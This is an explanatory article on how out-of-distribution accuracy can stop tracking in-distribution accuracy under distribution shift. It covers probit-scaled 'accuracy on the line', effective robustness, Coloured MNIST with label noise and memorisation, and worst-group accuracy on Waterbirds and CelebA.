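# Distribution shifts where out-of-distribution accuracy stops tracking in-distribution accuracy

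## What it means for one accuracy to track another

A classifier is a machine learning model that assigns a label to an input, such as a species to a photograph or a diagnosis to an X-ray. Developers train the model on labelled examples by adjusting its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. They set aside some labelled examples before training, and the share of these that the trained model labels correctly is its accuracy. This accuracy is a good forecast of how the model will do on more data of the same kind. It may or may not be a good forecast for other kinds of data, which many models are used on in practice.

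Suppose a team trains fifty models to tell cows from camels, using pictures from a stock-photo website. The pictures it holds back from training form an in-distribution (ID) test set, and a model's score on them is its ID accuracy. A zoo wants to use one of the models, but its cameras are cheaper and its animals stand on straw and concrete, so the team labels a few thousand zoo pictures to test the models. These pictures form an out-of-distribution (OOD) test set, and a model's score on them is its OOD accuracy. The labels to predict are still cow and camel, but the source of the data has changed, which researchers call a distribution shift. The team wants to know whether the model that does best on the stock photos will also do best at the zoo. OOD accuracy tracks ID accuracy when higher ID accuracy goes with higher OOD accuracy across the whole set of models.

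Most of those fifty models would be trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary method, which minimises the average loss (a numerical penalty for wrong answers) on the training data. They might differ in architecture, size or length of training, or only in the seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data.

### One dot per model

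Researchers study the relation with a scatter plot in which each dot is a model, with ID accuracy on the x-axis and OOD accuracy on the y-axis. A dot on the diagonal represents a model that is equally accurate on both test sets. Most dots lie below the diagonal because most models are less accurate on the OOD test set.

Raw percentages are a poor scale for such a plot. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so any trend has to flatten or bend near the top. A one-point gain also removes a larger share of the mistakes there. Going from 50% to 51% removes one mistake in fifty, while going from 98% to 99% removes half. The usual remedy is probit scaling, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. This function is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution, written Φ⁻¹.

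| Accuracy | Probit value |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 |
| 60% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.52 |
| 80% | 0.84 |
| 90% | 1.28 |
| 95% | 1.64 |
| 99% | 2.33 |

On this scale the step from 98% to 99% is about eleven times as long as the step from 50% to 51%.

With both axes scaled, one can fit a straight line through the dots:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

Suppose the slope a is 1 and the offset b is −0.5. A model with 70% ID accuracy gets about 51% on the new data, one with 90% gets about 78%, and one with 99% gets about 97%. The drops are 19, 12 and 2 percentage points, so models on one straight line on the probit scale can lose very different amounts of accuracy.

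R squared is the usual measure of how closely the dots follow the line. It is the share of the variation in (scaled) OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. A value of 1 means that every dot sits on the line, and a value near 0 means that the line accounts for almost none of the variation. Because R squared is also 1 when the dots sit exactly on a falling line, one also has to check the slope or the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses "accuracy on the line" for correlations above 0.3 and its inverse for those below −0.3, and treats anything between as weak. This cut-off is generous, since a correlation of 0.3 amounts to an R squared of only 0.09. The same phrase can therefore describe both a very narrow band of dots and a loose cloud with a slight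 upward tilt.

### Losing points without losing order

A drop in accuracy is different from a loss of correlation. If all fifty models lose exactly 10 points at the zoo, their ranking doesn't change, and the team should still pick the model that scored highest on the stock photos. If the models lose only 3 points on average but their ranking is scrambled, accuracy falls less, but the team can no longer rely on the stock-photo scores to pick the best model for the zoo.

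Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) report a well-known case of the first kind in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They built new test sets for two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in many more classes), by repeating the original collection procedures as closely as they could. On ImageNet, models lost 11 to 14 points, or roughly five years of progress in the field by the study's estimate, but their ranking barely changed. AlexNet, an early deep network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% but stayed in 64th place, and ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% to 67.0% but stayed 21st. The former leader slipped to third, though its new score matched the new leader's 72.2% to one decimal place. On CIFAR-10 the losses varied far more, from 2.9 points for the best model to 12.5 for the weakest, but the ranking again stayed nearly the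 same.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also found that rewording benchmark questions lowered language models' accuracy but largely preserved their relative order. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot-control models, by contrast, every model did substantially worse once conditions changed, and some also swapped places. FastWAM beat π0.5 by 97.8% to 93.3% under normal conditions but lost to it by 70.1% to 73.8% when conditions shifted during the task. One swapped pair does not establish an inverse trend, because a few swaps can occur even when out-of-distribution accuracy rises in a nearly straight line with in-distribution accuracy.

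### The baseline finding

Recht and colleagues had looked at close replicas of existing test sets, mostly with one family of neural networks. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) asked how far the regularity extends. They trained many models on data from one source, varying the architecture, training method, amount of data and random seed. They tested each model on held-out data from that source and on data from a second source, then plotted the two accuracies against each other on probit axes. The experiments covered more than 3,000 trained models and 100,000 test-set evaluations, with models ranging from nearest neighbours and random forests to large convolutional networks.

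For many shifts the dots fell almost exactly on a line. The following are some of the R squared values that Miller and colleagues report:

| Training data | Shifted test data | R squared | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a fresh collection by a similar procedure | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same classes, pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
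| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, the replica by Recht and colleagues | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW-WILDS, satellite images from 2002–2013 | Satellite images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| YCB-Objects, rendered household objects | The same objects under altered light and texture | 0.975 | 39 |

The satellite row probably matters most for practice because its shift comes from time and geography rather than an experimenter's design.

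Miller and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10.2, changing a model's size or regularisation, stopping its training early, or giving it as little as 1% of the training data changed both accuracies but almost always left the model on the same line. Older methods fell on the same line as deep networks. They conjectured that for shifts such as the one from CIFAR-10 to its replica CIFAR-10.1, the out-of-distribution accuracy of any model trained by empirical risk minimisation lies within one percentage point of the value on the line. They also found shifts where the line fails, including tissue slides from a new hospital, one version of a wildlife-camera task and images with added random noise.

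Classical theory bounds the gap between the two accuracies by a distance d between the two data distributions: |ID accuracy − OOD accuracy| ≤ d. Unless d is small, the bound allows models with the same ID accuracy to differ widely in OOD accuracy, and it does not imply a linear relationship between the two.

A similar relationship holds for language models when researchers compare losses instead of accuracies. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the trend relating a model's loss on one body of text to its loss on another, or on a task, depends mainly on the pretraining data (the text on which developers first train the model). Model size, architecture and training settings generally have limited influence.

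When the two accuracies follow a line, the best model for the new data can be found by picking the best one on the familiar test set. The team with the zoo contract can do that without labelling any zoo pictures.

### Distance from the line

A reliable linear relationship between the two accuracies also changes what counts as a robust model. Comparing models only by their scores on shifted data confuses robustness with general quality. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly better on the shifted data, but it started 10 points higher and lost 14 points, while the first lost 5.

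Their remedy is effective robustness:

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f)

Here β(x) is the OOD accuracy that the line fitted to ordinary models predicts for a model with ID accuracy x. A model on the line has zero effective robustness, however much its accuracy drops out of distribution. For the example, we can apply the ImageNet line that Recht and colleagues fitted in plain percentages: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2. It predicts 68.6% for the first model and 79.7% for the second, so their effective robustness is +6.4 and −3.7 points, respectively.

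Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that few got far above the line. On the ImageNet replica, the main outliers among accurate models were some that had trained on much more data, but their gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5. Another network, trained on 300 million images, gained nothing.

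A model with high effective robustness is not necessarily a good model. Miller and colleagues point out that if a model on the probit line answers at random some fixed share of the time, both of its accuracies fall towards chance, but it moves above the line, so its effective robustness rises even as the model gets worse. Taori and colleagues therefore pair the measure with relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention causes. Models trained to withstand tiny deliberate changes to pixels averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test of near-identical video frames. Among the ResNet-50 networks in the comparison, however, their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, which means that the ordinary networks were more accurate on those frames on average.

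Later work still controls for ID accuracy. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests image classifiers under gradually increasing disturbances. Larger models did better on the shifted images, but this advantage vanished once the researchers controlled for ID accuracy. For one family of models it turned negative, with a partial correlation of −0.358. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) applies the same control to language models before testing whether success on one OOD test set is associated with success on another.

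### What can change between two data sets

The cases where the line breaks depend on which features of a picture a model uses, which has not mattered so far. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of cows and camels. If the cows in the training pictures mostly stand on pasture and the camels on sand, a model can learn to treat any animal on green grass as a cow. Grass is then a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but is uninformative or misleading after the shift. The shape of the animal is a core feature, whose relation to the label stays the same. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalizes this by splitting an input x into a core part xᶜ and a spurious part xˢ. Given a label y, the distribution P(xᶜ|y) is the same in training and test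 data, while P(xˢ|y) differs.

Shifts themselves come in several kinds, which can occur together:

- In a covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common while the relation of input to label stays fixed, as when the zoo has more night-time pictures.
- In a subpopulation shift, only the proportions of groups change, and every group was already present in the training data: cows on sand were 2% of all pictures and are now 30%.
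- In a change of the input-label relation, or a shift in P(Y|X), the same input calls for a different label or a different probability of it. Cows and camels offer no natural example, but income prediction does, since the same age, job and schooling may go with different earnings in another region.

### Five shapes a scatter plot can take

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, tested the line on a much more varied collection of shifts. They formed 172 pairs of ID and OOD data from 36 image datasets and fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks, training each further on an ID set after its initial training on ImageNet. They found a clear line for only some of the pairs. They describe four typical patterns, and Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) add a fifth in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on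 Real-world Datasets*.

In the familiar pattern, out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy rises with in-distribution (ID) accuracy along a line, as it did, for example, between clip art and sketches of the same objects. Anyone choosing a model in this case can choose the one with the highest ID accuracy.

When the points form a vertical line, the models all do about equally well on the ID data, often close to 100%, but vary widely on the OOD data. Networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs showed this pattern. The underlying problem is called underspecification. Many models fit the training task equally well but behave differently after a shift, because several features in the training data work and the data does not determine which to use. ID accuracy cannot distinguish these models, and relying on a favourite architecture does not help much either, since Wenzel and colleagues found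 that the order of the models was largely random from one pair of datasets to the next. Choosing between them requires outside information, such as labelled examples from the new source or, if there are none, examples from a third source. Averaged over the whole study, accuracy on other held-out OOD data predicted OOD accuracy better than ID accuracy did.

A horizontal line near the bottom of the plot means that nothing the models learned carries over, as happens between infographics and quick doodles. The models' ID accuracies may differ a lot, but they all fail on the shifted data, so the team needs different training data or a method with more knowledge of the task built in.

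Some plots show no clear trend. Teney and colleagues found this when comparing accuracy at two wildlife-camera locations. They interpret it as another case of underspecification, perhaps in tasks hard enough that training runs also end at different ID accuracies. This pattern seems more dangerous in practice than the vertical line, because the ID scores differ and people may use them to rank models, even though that ranking has no bearing on the new site.

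The fifth shape is the falling line, or inverse correlation, where models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. For example, a second zoo might keep its cows on sand and its camels on grass. The more a model relies on the ground, the better it does on the stock photos and the worse it does at this zoo. Selecting for ID accuracy would then favor the wrong models, and the zoo would have to accept lower accuracy on the stock photos to get a better one.

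Wenzel and colleagues did not see this pattern in any of their 172 pairs, and they concluded that maximising ID accuracy remains a good strategy for maximising OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues found it in tissue slides and then in four of five further datasets, and they argue that earlier studies had compared too narrow a selection of models to notice it. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Wenzel and colleagues describe what usually happens across benchmark datasets. Their advice seems sound as a default, but it doesn't help someone whose own shift is an exception.

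It is hard to tell from the benchmarks how rare the exceptions are. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) found that most of the leading OOD test sets show accuracy on the line. They consider this a fault in the test sets. They argue that in-distribution and OOD accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation under a shift where relying on spurious features lowers accuracy, so benchmarks that show this correlation mostly leave out such shifts.

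## Coloured digits: a cue that reverses by design

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced Coloured MNIST in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. It is a small data set in which relying on a spurious feature is certain to lower accuracy after the shift. It adds colour to MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Because they set every probability in the data set, one can calculate by hand how much ID accuracy a model gains from the spurious feature and how much OOD accuracy it loses.

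They made each picture in three steps:

1. Digits 0 to 4 get the label 0, and digits 5 to 9 get the label 1.
2. A random 25% of the labels flip to the other value. This is label noise, and the label after the flip is the one the model has to predict, both in training and at test.
3. The picture becomes red if its final label is 1 and green if it is 0, with exceptions. The colour is the wrong one for 20% of the pictures in one training set, for 10% in a second training set and for 90% in the test set.

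The digit's shape is the core feature, and it matches the label on 75% of the pictures in every set. Colour is the spurious feature, and it matches the label on 85% of the pictures in the two training sets combined but on 10% of the test pictures. Because step 3 uses the label from step 2, colour also carries information that shape cannot. In the training sets, a handwritten 3 whose label has flipped to 1 still looks like a 3, but it is probably red.

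Colour and shape indicate different labels on 32.5% of the pooled training pictures, and colour gives the correct label on about 65% of those. The model with the best possible ID accuracy therefore always predicts the label that colour indicates. On the test set, colour gives the correct label on only about 4% of the pictures where the two cues conflict.

Networks trained by ERM do roughly what this predicts. Arjovsky and colleagues measured 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test set, where guessing would give 50%. No model can average more than 85% on unseen pictures from the training environments, so the networks probably memorised some of the training pictures.

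Invariant Risk Minimization proposes a training method of the same name (IRM), which penalises a model for using features, such as colour, whose relation to the label differs between the training sets. IRM reached 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% at test, about 17 points lower than standard training on the familiar data and about 50 points higher on the shifted data. A network given only greyscale images did better than IRM on both, with 73.5% and 73.0%, so even here not every pair of models follows the inverse trend.

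### What a point of ID accuracy costs

Suppose a model follows colour on a randomly chosen share p of the pictures and shape on the rest. If the ID data come from the training set where colour is right 90% of the time, then in percent:

ID accuracy = 75(1 − p) + 90p = 75 + 15p

OOD accuracy = 75(1 − p) + 10p = 75 − 65p

Each point of ID accuracy gained through colour lowers OOD accuracy by 65/15, or about 4.3, points. On the pooled training data, where colour is right 85% of the time, ID accuracy is only 75 + 10p and the loss rises to 6.5 points. The table uses the 90% set and also covers the case without label noise, where shape is always right.

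| Share p that follows colour | ID, 25% noise | OOD, 25% noise | ID, no noise | OOD, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 78% | 62% | 98% | 82% |
| 0.4 | 81% | 49% | 96% | 64% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 36% | 94% | 46% |
| 0.8 | 87% | 23% | 92% | 28% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

The formula fits measured accuracies closely, even though a real network doesn't pick a feature at random for each picture. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) reports a version with 20% label noise and three test sets, in which colour predicts the label correctly 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. The ERM network scored 88.4%, 55.0% and 21.7%. With p = 0.83, the formula gives 88.3%, 55.1% and 21.9%.

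The reversal matters most when someone has to choose a model without seeing any shifted data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared training algorithms on Coloured MNIST, choosing each algorithm's settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training sources. All nine algorithms in its table, several of them designed for distribution shift, scored between 10.0% and 10.5% on the set with reversed colours, which is the accuracy of a model that always follows colour.

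ERM does not always fail on these pictures. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained it on the reversed set and one of the other two, then tested it on the third, it scored about 73%, close to the 75% achievable from shape alone. Colour matches the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled training pictures, depending on the pair, so a model gains nothing by following it.

### Taking the label noise away

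In the right half of the table, colour reverses just as before, but the two accuracies now fall together. Without label noise, shape gives the right answer on every picture, while colour is wrong on 10% of the ID pictures, so following colour lowers ID accuracy too. ID accuracy is 100 − 10p and OOD accuracy is 100 − 90p, so the models lie on a steeply rising line, and the model with the best ID accuracy also has the best OOD accuracy.

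For a noise rate η, the ID accuracy on the 90% set is (1 − η) + (η − 0.1)p. Following colour improves accuracy when η is above 0.1, or above 0.15 on the pooled training data. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) tested this in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* by training on Coloured MNIST with different amounts of noise. ERM networks learned colour when the noise was high. At low noise they learned shape, and below 10% they did well on the reversed test set.

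A side result in the same study supports the reading that the ERM network stops relying on colour when noise is low. Creager and colleagues' method uses an ERM network to find the pictures where a spurious feature misleads, so the network has to rely on that feature. The method failed at low noise, but it worked at every noise level when they replaced the network with a hand-written rule that used only colour.

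The arithmetic describes what a model gains by using colour, but training does not always find the most accurate solution. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network can settle on the spurious feature even when every label is correct. In its example, the spurious feature predicts the label correctly on 90% of the training data and is easier to learn than the core feature. If inputs also contain random details unique to each example, the model can learn the spurious feature first and then use those details to memorise the remaining 10%. Its training loss then reaches zero, so further training does not teach it the core feature. Without such details, the model has to learn the core feature to get the remaining 10% right.

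This failure lowers OOD accuracy but doesn't by itself produce an inverse correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. In the limit that Bayat and colleagues analyse, the memorising model follows the spurious feature on all new inputs. On held-out ID data, it would score about 90%, while a model using the core feature would score close to 100%, so the better model would still have higher ID accuracy. Label noise can remove this advantage by lowering the core-feature model's score.

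### Memorised noise in digits and satellite images

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, studied what happens when networks also memorise wrong labels. They trained small networks of different widths on their own version of the coloured digits until the networks fitted every training label. They tested them on fresh digits with correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. ID and OOD accuracy rose together at the two lower levels of label noise in their plots, but were negatively correlated at the two higher levels.

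Their colours were much less informative than the original ones. Colour agreed with the label on 35% of the pictures in one training set and 70% in the other, against 10% at test. If these are plain agreement rates, colour is right on 52.5% of the pooled training pictures, barely better than chance. The accuracy gained by following colour could then hardly explain the negative correlation, and memorisation would have to explain most of it.

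For a more realistic test, Sanyal and colleagues used FMoW, the satellite images for which Miller and colleagues had found an almost perfect line. They used a version in which each of five labels was artificially paired with one part of the world: military facilities with Asia, smokestacks with Europe, places of worship with Africa, recreational facilities with the Americas and single-unit housing with Oceania. In the training data, 90% of the images followed this pairing. They also corrupted labels with probability 0.5. The OOD data were the benchmark's original test images, which come from a later period and lack the artificial pairing, so the link between region and label disappears instead of reversing.

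They fine-tuned more than 400 networks, all pretrained on ImageNet, with different architectures, widths, learning rates and amounts of regularisation. They sorted the results into three plots:

- Networks that had memorised the noisy labels showed an inverse correlation.
- Networks that had fitted a noiseless version of the data equally completely showed a positive correlation.
- Networks that had trained on the noisy labels without memorising them all, because of early stopping, stronger regularisation or smaller width, showed a positive but weaker correlation.

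A further run kept the noise but removed the spurious pairing of regions and labels. ID accuracy was then almost uncorrelated with OOD accuracy. In these images, the correlation became negative only when the pairing, the noise and memorisation were all present.

The comparison between memorising and non-memorising networks is the least controlled of these, because early stopping and regularisation change more about a network than whether it has memorised its labels. The comparison between noisy and noiseless data is stronger evidence, since the networks in both plots fit their training labels completely.

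The noise rate is also far above what most practitioners face. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) puts the share of wrong labels in real-world data sets at roughly 5%, a tenth of the rate used on the satellite images. The experiment shows that an inverse correlation can occur in photographs of real places, but it gives little evidence of how often ordinary labelling mistakes cause one.

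### Why irrelevant features can do the damage

Sanyal and colleagues also prove a theorem that explains how memorisation could cause the harm. In the theorem, a linear classifier multiplies each feature xᵢ of an input by a learned weight ŵᵢ and labels the input positive if the sum is above zero. A few features determine the true label, and the rest are irrelevant "nuisance" features. The shift adds a random amount δᵢ, with average νᵢ, to each nuisance feature and leaves the other features unchanged.

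Let m be the number of nuisance features to which the classifier gives a non-zero weight. The theorem needs three conditions, with both sums running over these m features:

- **Sensitivity:** τ ≤ |ŵᵢ| ≤ M for each of them. The classifier relies on every one at least a little, and on none without limit.
- **Misalignment:** Σ ŵᵢνᵢ ≤ −γ Σ |ŵᵢ|, with γ above zero. On average, the shift pushes the score of a positive input down.
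- **Small margin:** ŵ·x ≤ τγm for every input x that the classifier labels positive. No score starts so high that it is safe from the push.

The first two conditions imply that the average shift lowers the score by at least τγm, and the third that no positive score is higher than this. What remains is the random variation of the shift around its average. Variation in separate features partly cancels out, so its total grows only with the square root of m, while the downward push grows with m itself. If C is the highest positive score and σ limits the random spread in each feature, then for an input with a positive score

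P(the score falls to zero or below) ≥ 1 − exp(−m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²))

For example, when τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.25, σ = 0.5 and C = 2, and the model uses 100 nuisance features, the shift overturns a positive answer with probability at least 39%. With 200 features, the probability is above 99.9%. A corollary relaxes the requirement that all scores be small. If only some inputs have small margins, the bound applies to that fraction.

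Label noise affects the sensitivity condition. The features that determine the true label can't explain a wrong one, so a classifier that fits wrong labels has to put weight on nuisance features. On fresh data from the same source, these weights add random errors that largely cancel, so ID accuracy may suffer little. The errors add up after a shift that moves the nuisance features in an unfavourable direction.

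### Whether more data helps

Under this mechanism, a classifier trained on more data should use more nuisance features and give them larger weights, because it has more wrong labels to fit. At a noise rate of 20%, a training set of 300 examples contains about 60 wrong labels, and one of 3,000 contains about 600. The larger training set should also help the classifier learn the relevant feature more precisely, which raises ID accuracy.

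Sanyal and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with one relevant feature and 299 nuisance features. With label noise, larger training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy; without it, they raised both. Stronger regularisation improved both accuracies, but with noisy labels, larger training sets still led to lower OOD accuracy at every regularisation strength tested.

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, reached the opposite conclusion about size, although they agree that label noise makes ERM rely more on spurious features. They compare two ways for a linear model to fit a noisy training set perfectly. It can use the core feature and memorise the wrong labels, or it can use the spurious feature and memorise the wrong labels plus the examples where that feature misleads. If the spurious feature agrees with the true label on a share r of n examples,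 and labels then flip at rate η, the spurious solution has to memorise more examples by

n(1 − r)(1 − 2η)

For 1,000 examples and r = 0.9, a model that uses the spurious feature must memorise 100 more examples than one that uses the core feature if there is no noise, 50 more at 25% noise and 20 more at 40%. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights. Memorising adds weight, but the spurious feature itself needs less weight than the core feature. By reducing the extra memorising, noise makes gradient descent more likely to favour the spurious solution, even though the core feature remains more accurate. More data has the reverse effect, because the number of extra examples to memorise grows in proportion to n. In Qiao and Low's simulations, larger training sets reduced all test errors despite the noise.

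*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) found an effect in the same direction on a variant of Coloured MNIST. ERM's OOD accuracy rose from 69% with 500 training examples to 90% with 2,000, and the gap between ERM and a network without access to colour shrank from 13 points to 3.

These findings are compatible because the shifts differ. Sanyal and colleagues' simulated shift moves the features that the model used for memorising, so every further memorised label adds to the damage. Qiao and Low change how often the spurious feature agrees with the label but leave the nuisance features as they were, so extra data mainly supplies more examples where the spurious feature is wrong. Coloured digits seem closer to Qiao and Low's shift, and collecting more data is more likely to help than to hurt unless colour is the better predictor in the training data. In that case, as in the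 original 25% version, a model trained on even unlimited data from the same sources would rely on colour.

### How far the theorem reaches

The misalignment condition is the most demanding part of the theorem. In the simulation, Sanyal and colleagues trained each classifier and then built the shift from its weights, moving each nuisance feature by an average of 0.25 in the direction that hurts that classifier. Each model in the plot was therefore tested on its own worst-case shift, whereas a new hospital or camera produces the same shift for every model.

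They defend the condition by arguing that a real shift is unlikely to be exactly neutral with respect to a model's weights, and that a slight misalignment is enough. Their simulation only partly supports this. The correlation was inverse when the angle between the shift and the most harmful direction was below 45 degrees, but became positive as the angle approached 90. In 299 dimensions, a random direction is typically only about three degrees from perpendicular to any given set of weights, so a shift unrelated to what the model has learned would usually fall in the harmless range.

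A spurious feature can make in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy correlate, because many models learn the same colour or region cue and a shift that reverses it hurts all of them. This may be why the two accuracies were almost uncorrelated on the satellite images once the researchers removed the link between region and label.

The theorem covers only linear classifiers, so the evidence for deep networks comes from the experiments on digits and satellite images. The theorem also assumes that the shift does not change the relevant features, so it does not apply to blurred or differently stained images, or to any change in the relation between inputs and labels.

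Evidence from less artificial data is mixed. Qiao and Low found that IRM and a related method withstood label noise much better than ERM on coloured digits, but not on photographs. They suspect this is because pretraining shortens training, leaving models less time to memorise, and because spurious features in real data are often harder to learn than a colour.

Later work has focused more on label noise than on the correlation itself. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) cites Sanyal and colleagues' finding in developing a method for data with both wrong labels and a distribution shift. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) questions the assumption that wrong labels are spread evenly. It tests methods with up to 60% of labels wrong in the small groups where the spurious feature misleads, and none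 wrong elsewhere. Errors in those groups are particularly harmful because a model needs their examples to learn that the spurious feature is unreliable.

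## Birds and faces: average accuracy against worst-group accuracy

On the coloured digits, the shift reversed the link between colour and label. A subpopulation shift is milder, changing only the proportions of groups, but it can also stop out-of-distribution accuracy from tracking in-distribution accuracy. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) set up two image tasks of this kind that have since become standard tests.

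The first dataset, Waterbirds, consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. The core feature is the bird, which is labeled as a waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards) or a landbird (all others). The spurious feature is the background, which is water or forest and matches the bird in 95% of the training images.

The second task uses CelebA, an existing collection of celebrity portraits. The model has to tell whether the person is blond, and the spurious feature is gender. In the training data, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men.

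Each task has four groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, count the training pictures in each:

| Group | Training pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
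| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% |

ID accuracy here is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the training data. The usual OOD measure is worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any group. Accuracy on any mix of the groups is also a weighted average of the group accuracies, so changing the proportions cannot lower it below worst-group accuracy.

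The rarest group, waterbirds on land, hardly affects average accuracy. If a model's accuracy on this group rises from 60% to 90%, its ID accuracy rises by only 0.35 points, and a loss of half a point on landbirds on land cancels the gain. A rule based only on the background would score 95% on average and get every picture in the two rare bird groups wrong.

### What ordinary training learns

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, on both tasks. With ERM and the usual settings, its average accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0% and 41.1%. Even in the worst group, the network classified at least 99.9% of the training pictures correctly. It had probably memorised many of the rare pictures instead of using them to learn, for example, what a waterbird looks like on land.

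Stopping training after a single pass through the data prevents memorisation, but on Waterbirds it lowered average accuracy to 93.8% and worst-group accuracy to 6.7%, which is close to what the background rule would score. A strong penalty on large weights gave 95.7% and 21.3%. The three ERM settings therefore rank in the same order on both measures, so choosing among them by ID accuracy would also select the best one for the rare group. On CelebA the rankings differ, because the strong penalty gave the highest average accuracy (95.8%) but a lower worst-group accuracy (37.8%) than the usual settings.

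Three settings are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that ordinary training alone does not necessarily produce an inverse correlation on Waterbirds, and that the pattern depends on which other models are plotted.

### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) changes what the training minimises. Let L_g be the average loss on group g, n_g the number of training examples in it and n the total number. Then:

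ERM minimises Σ (n_g / n) · L_g

Group DRO minimises the largest L_g

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws an example and raises the weight of that example's group, with a larger increase for a larger loss. It rescales the weights to sum to one, then updates the network on that example with a step proportional to the group's weight. Groups with high loss soon dominate training. The method requires a group label for every training example, but not for the test examples.

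Group DRO fails if the network can memorise the training data, because the training loss is then near zero in every group, leaving no worst group to improve. With the usual settings, group DRO and ERM both reached 41.1% accuracy on CelebA's worst group. With a weight penalty strong enough to prevent a perfect fit, group DRO reached 86.7% and ERM 37.8%.

A simpler remedy is group balancing, which draws training examples from each group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues compared all three methods after a search over penalties and training lengths:

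| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Group balancing | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

On Waterbirds, ranking the methods by average accuracy reverses their ranking by worst-group accuracy. Balancing lowers average accuracy by 1.9 points but raises worst-group accuracy by 24.3. Compared with balancing, Group DRO lowers average accuracy by 1.6 points and raises worst-group accuracy by only 3.4.

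An even cruder way to balance the groups is to discard pictures until every group is as small as the smallest. Idrissi and colleagues did this with Waterbirds, which left 224 of the 4,795 pictures, under 5%. A network trained on those reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, against 87.1% for group DRO trained on all the pictures, a difference within the error bars. On CelebA, discarding pictures gave 85.6% and group DRO gave 86.9%.

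Their ERM baseline, which is perhaps more informative, reached 85.5% on Waterbirds' worst group, more than 20 points above the ERM figure in the table. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which is data held back for choosing between models. When they chose by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy across their four benchmarks fell by 15.6 points for ERM and 14.9 for group DRO. Much of the apparent benefit of a special training method can therefore come from choosing the model by worst-group accuracy.

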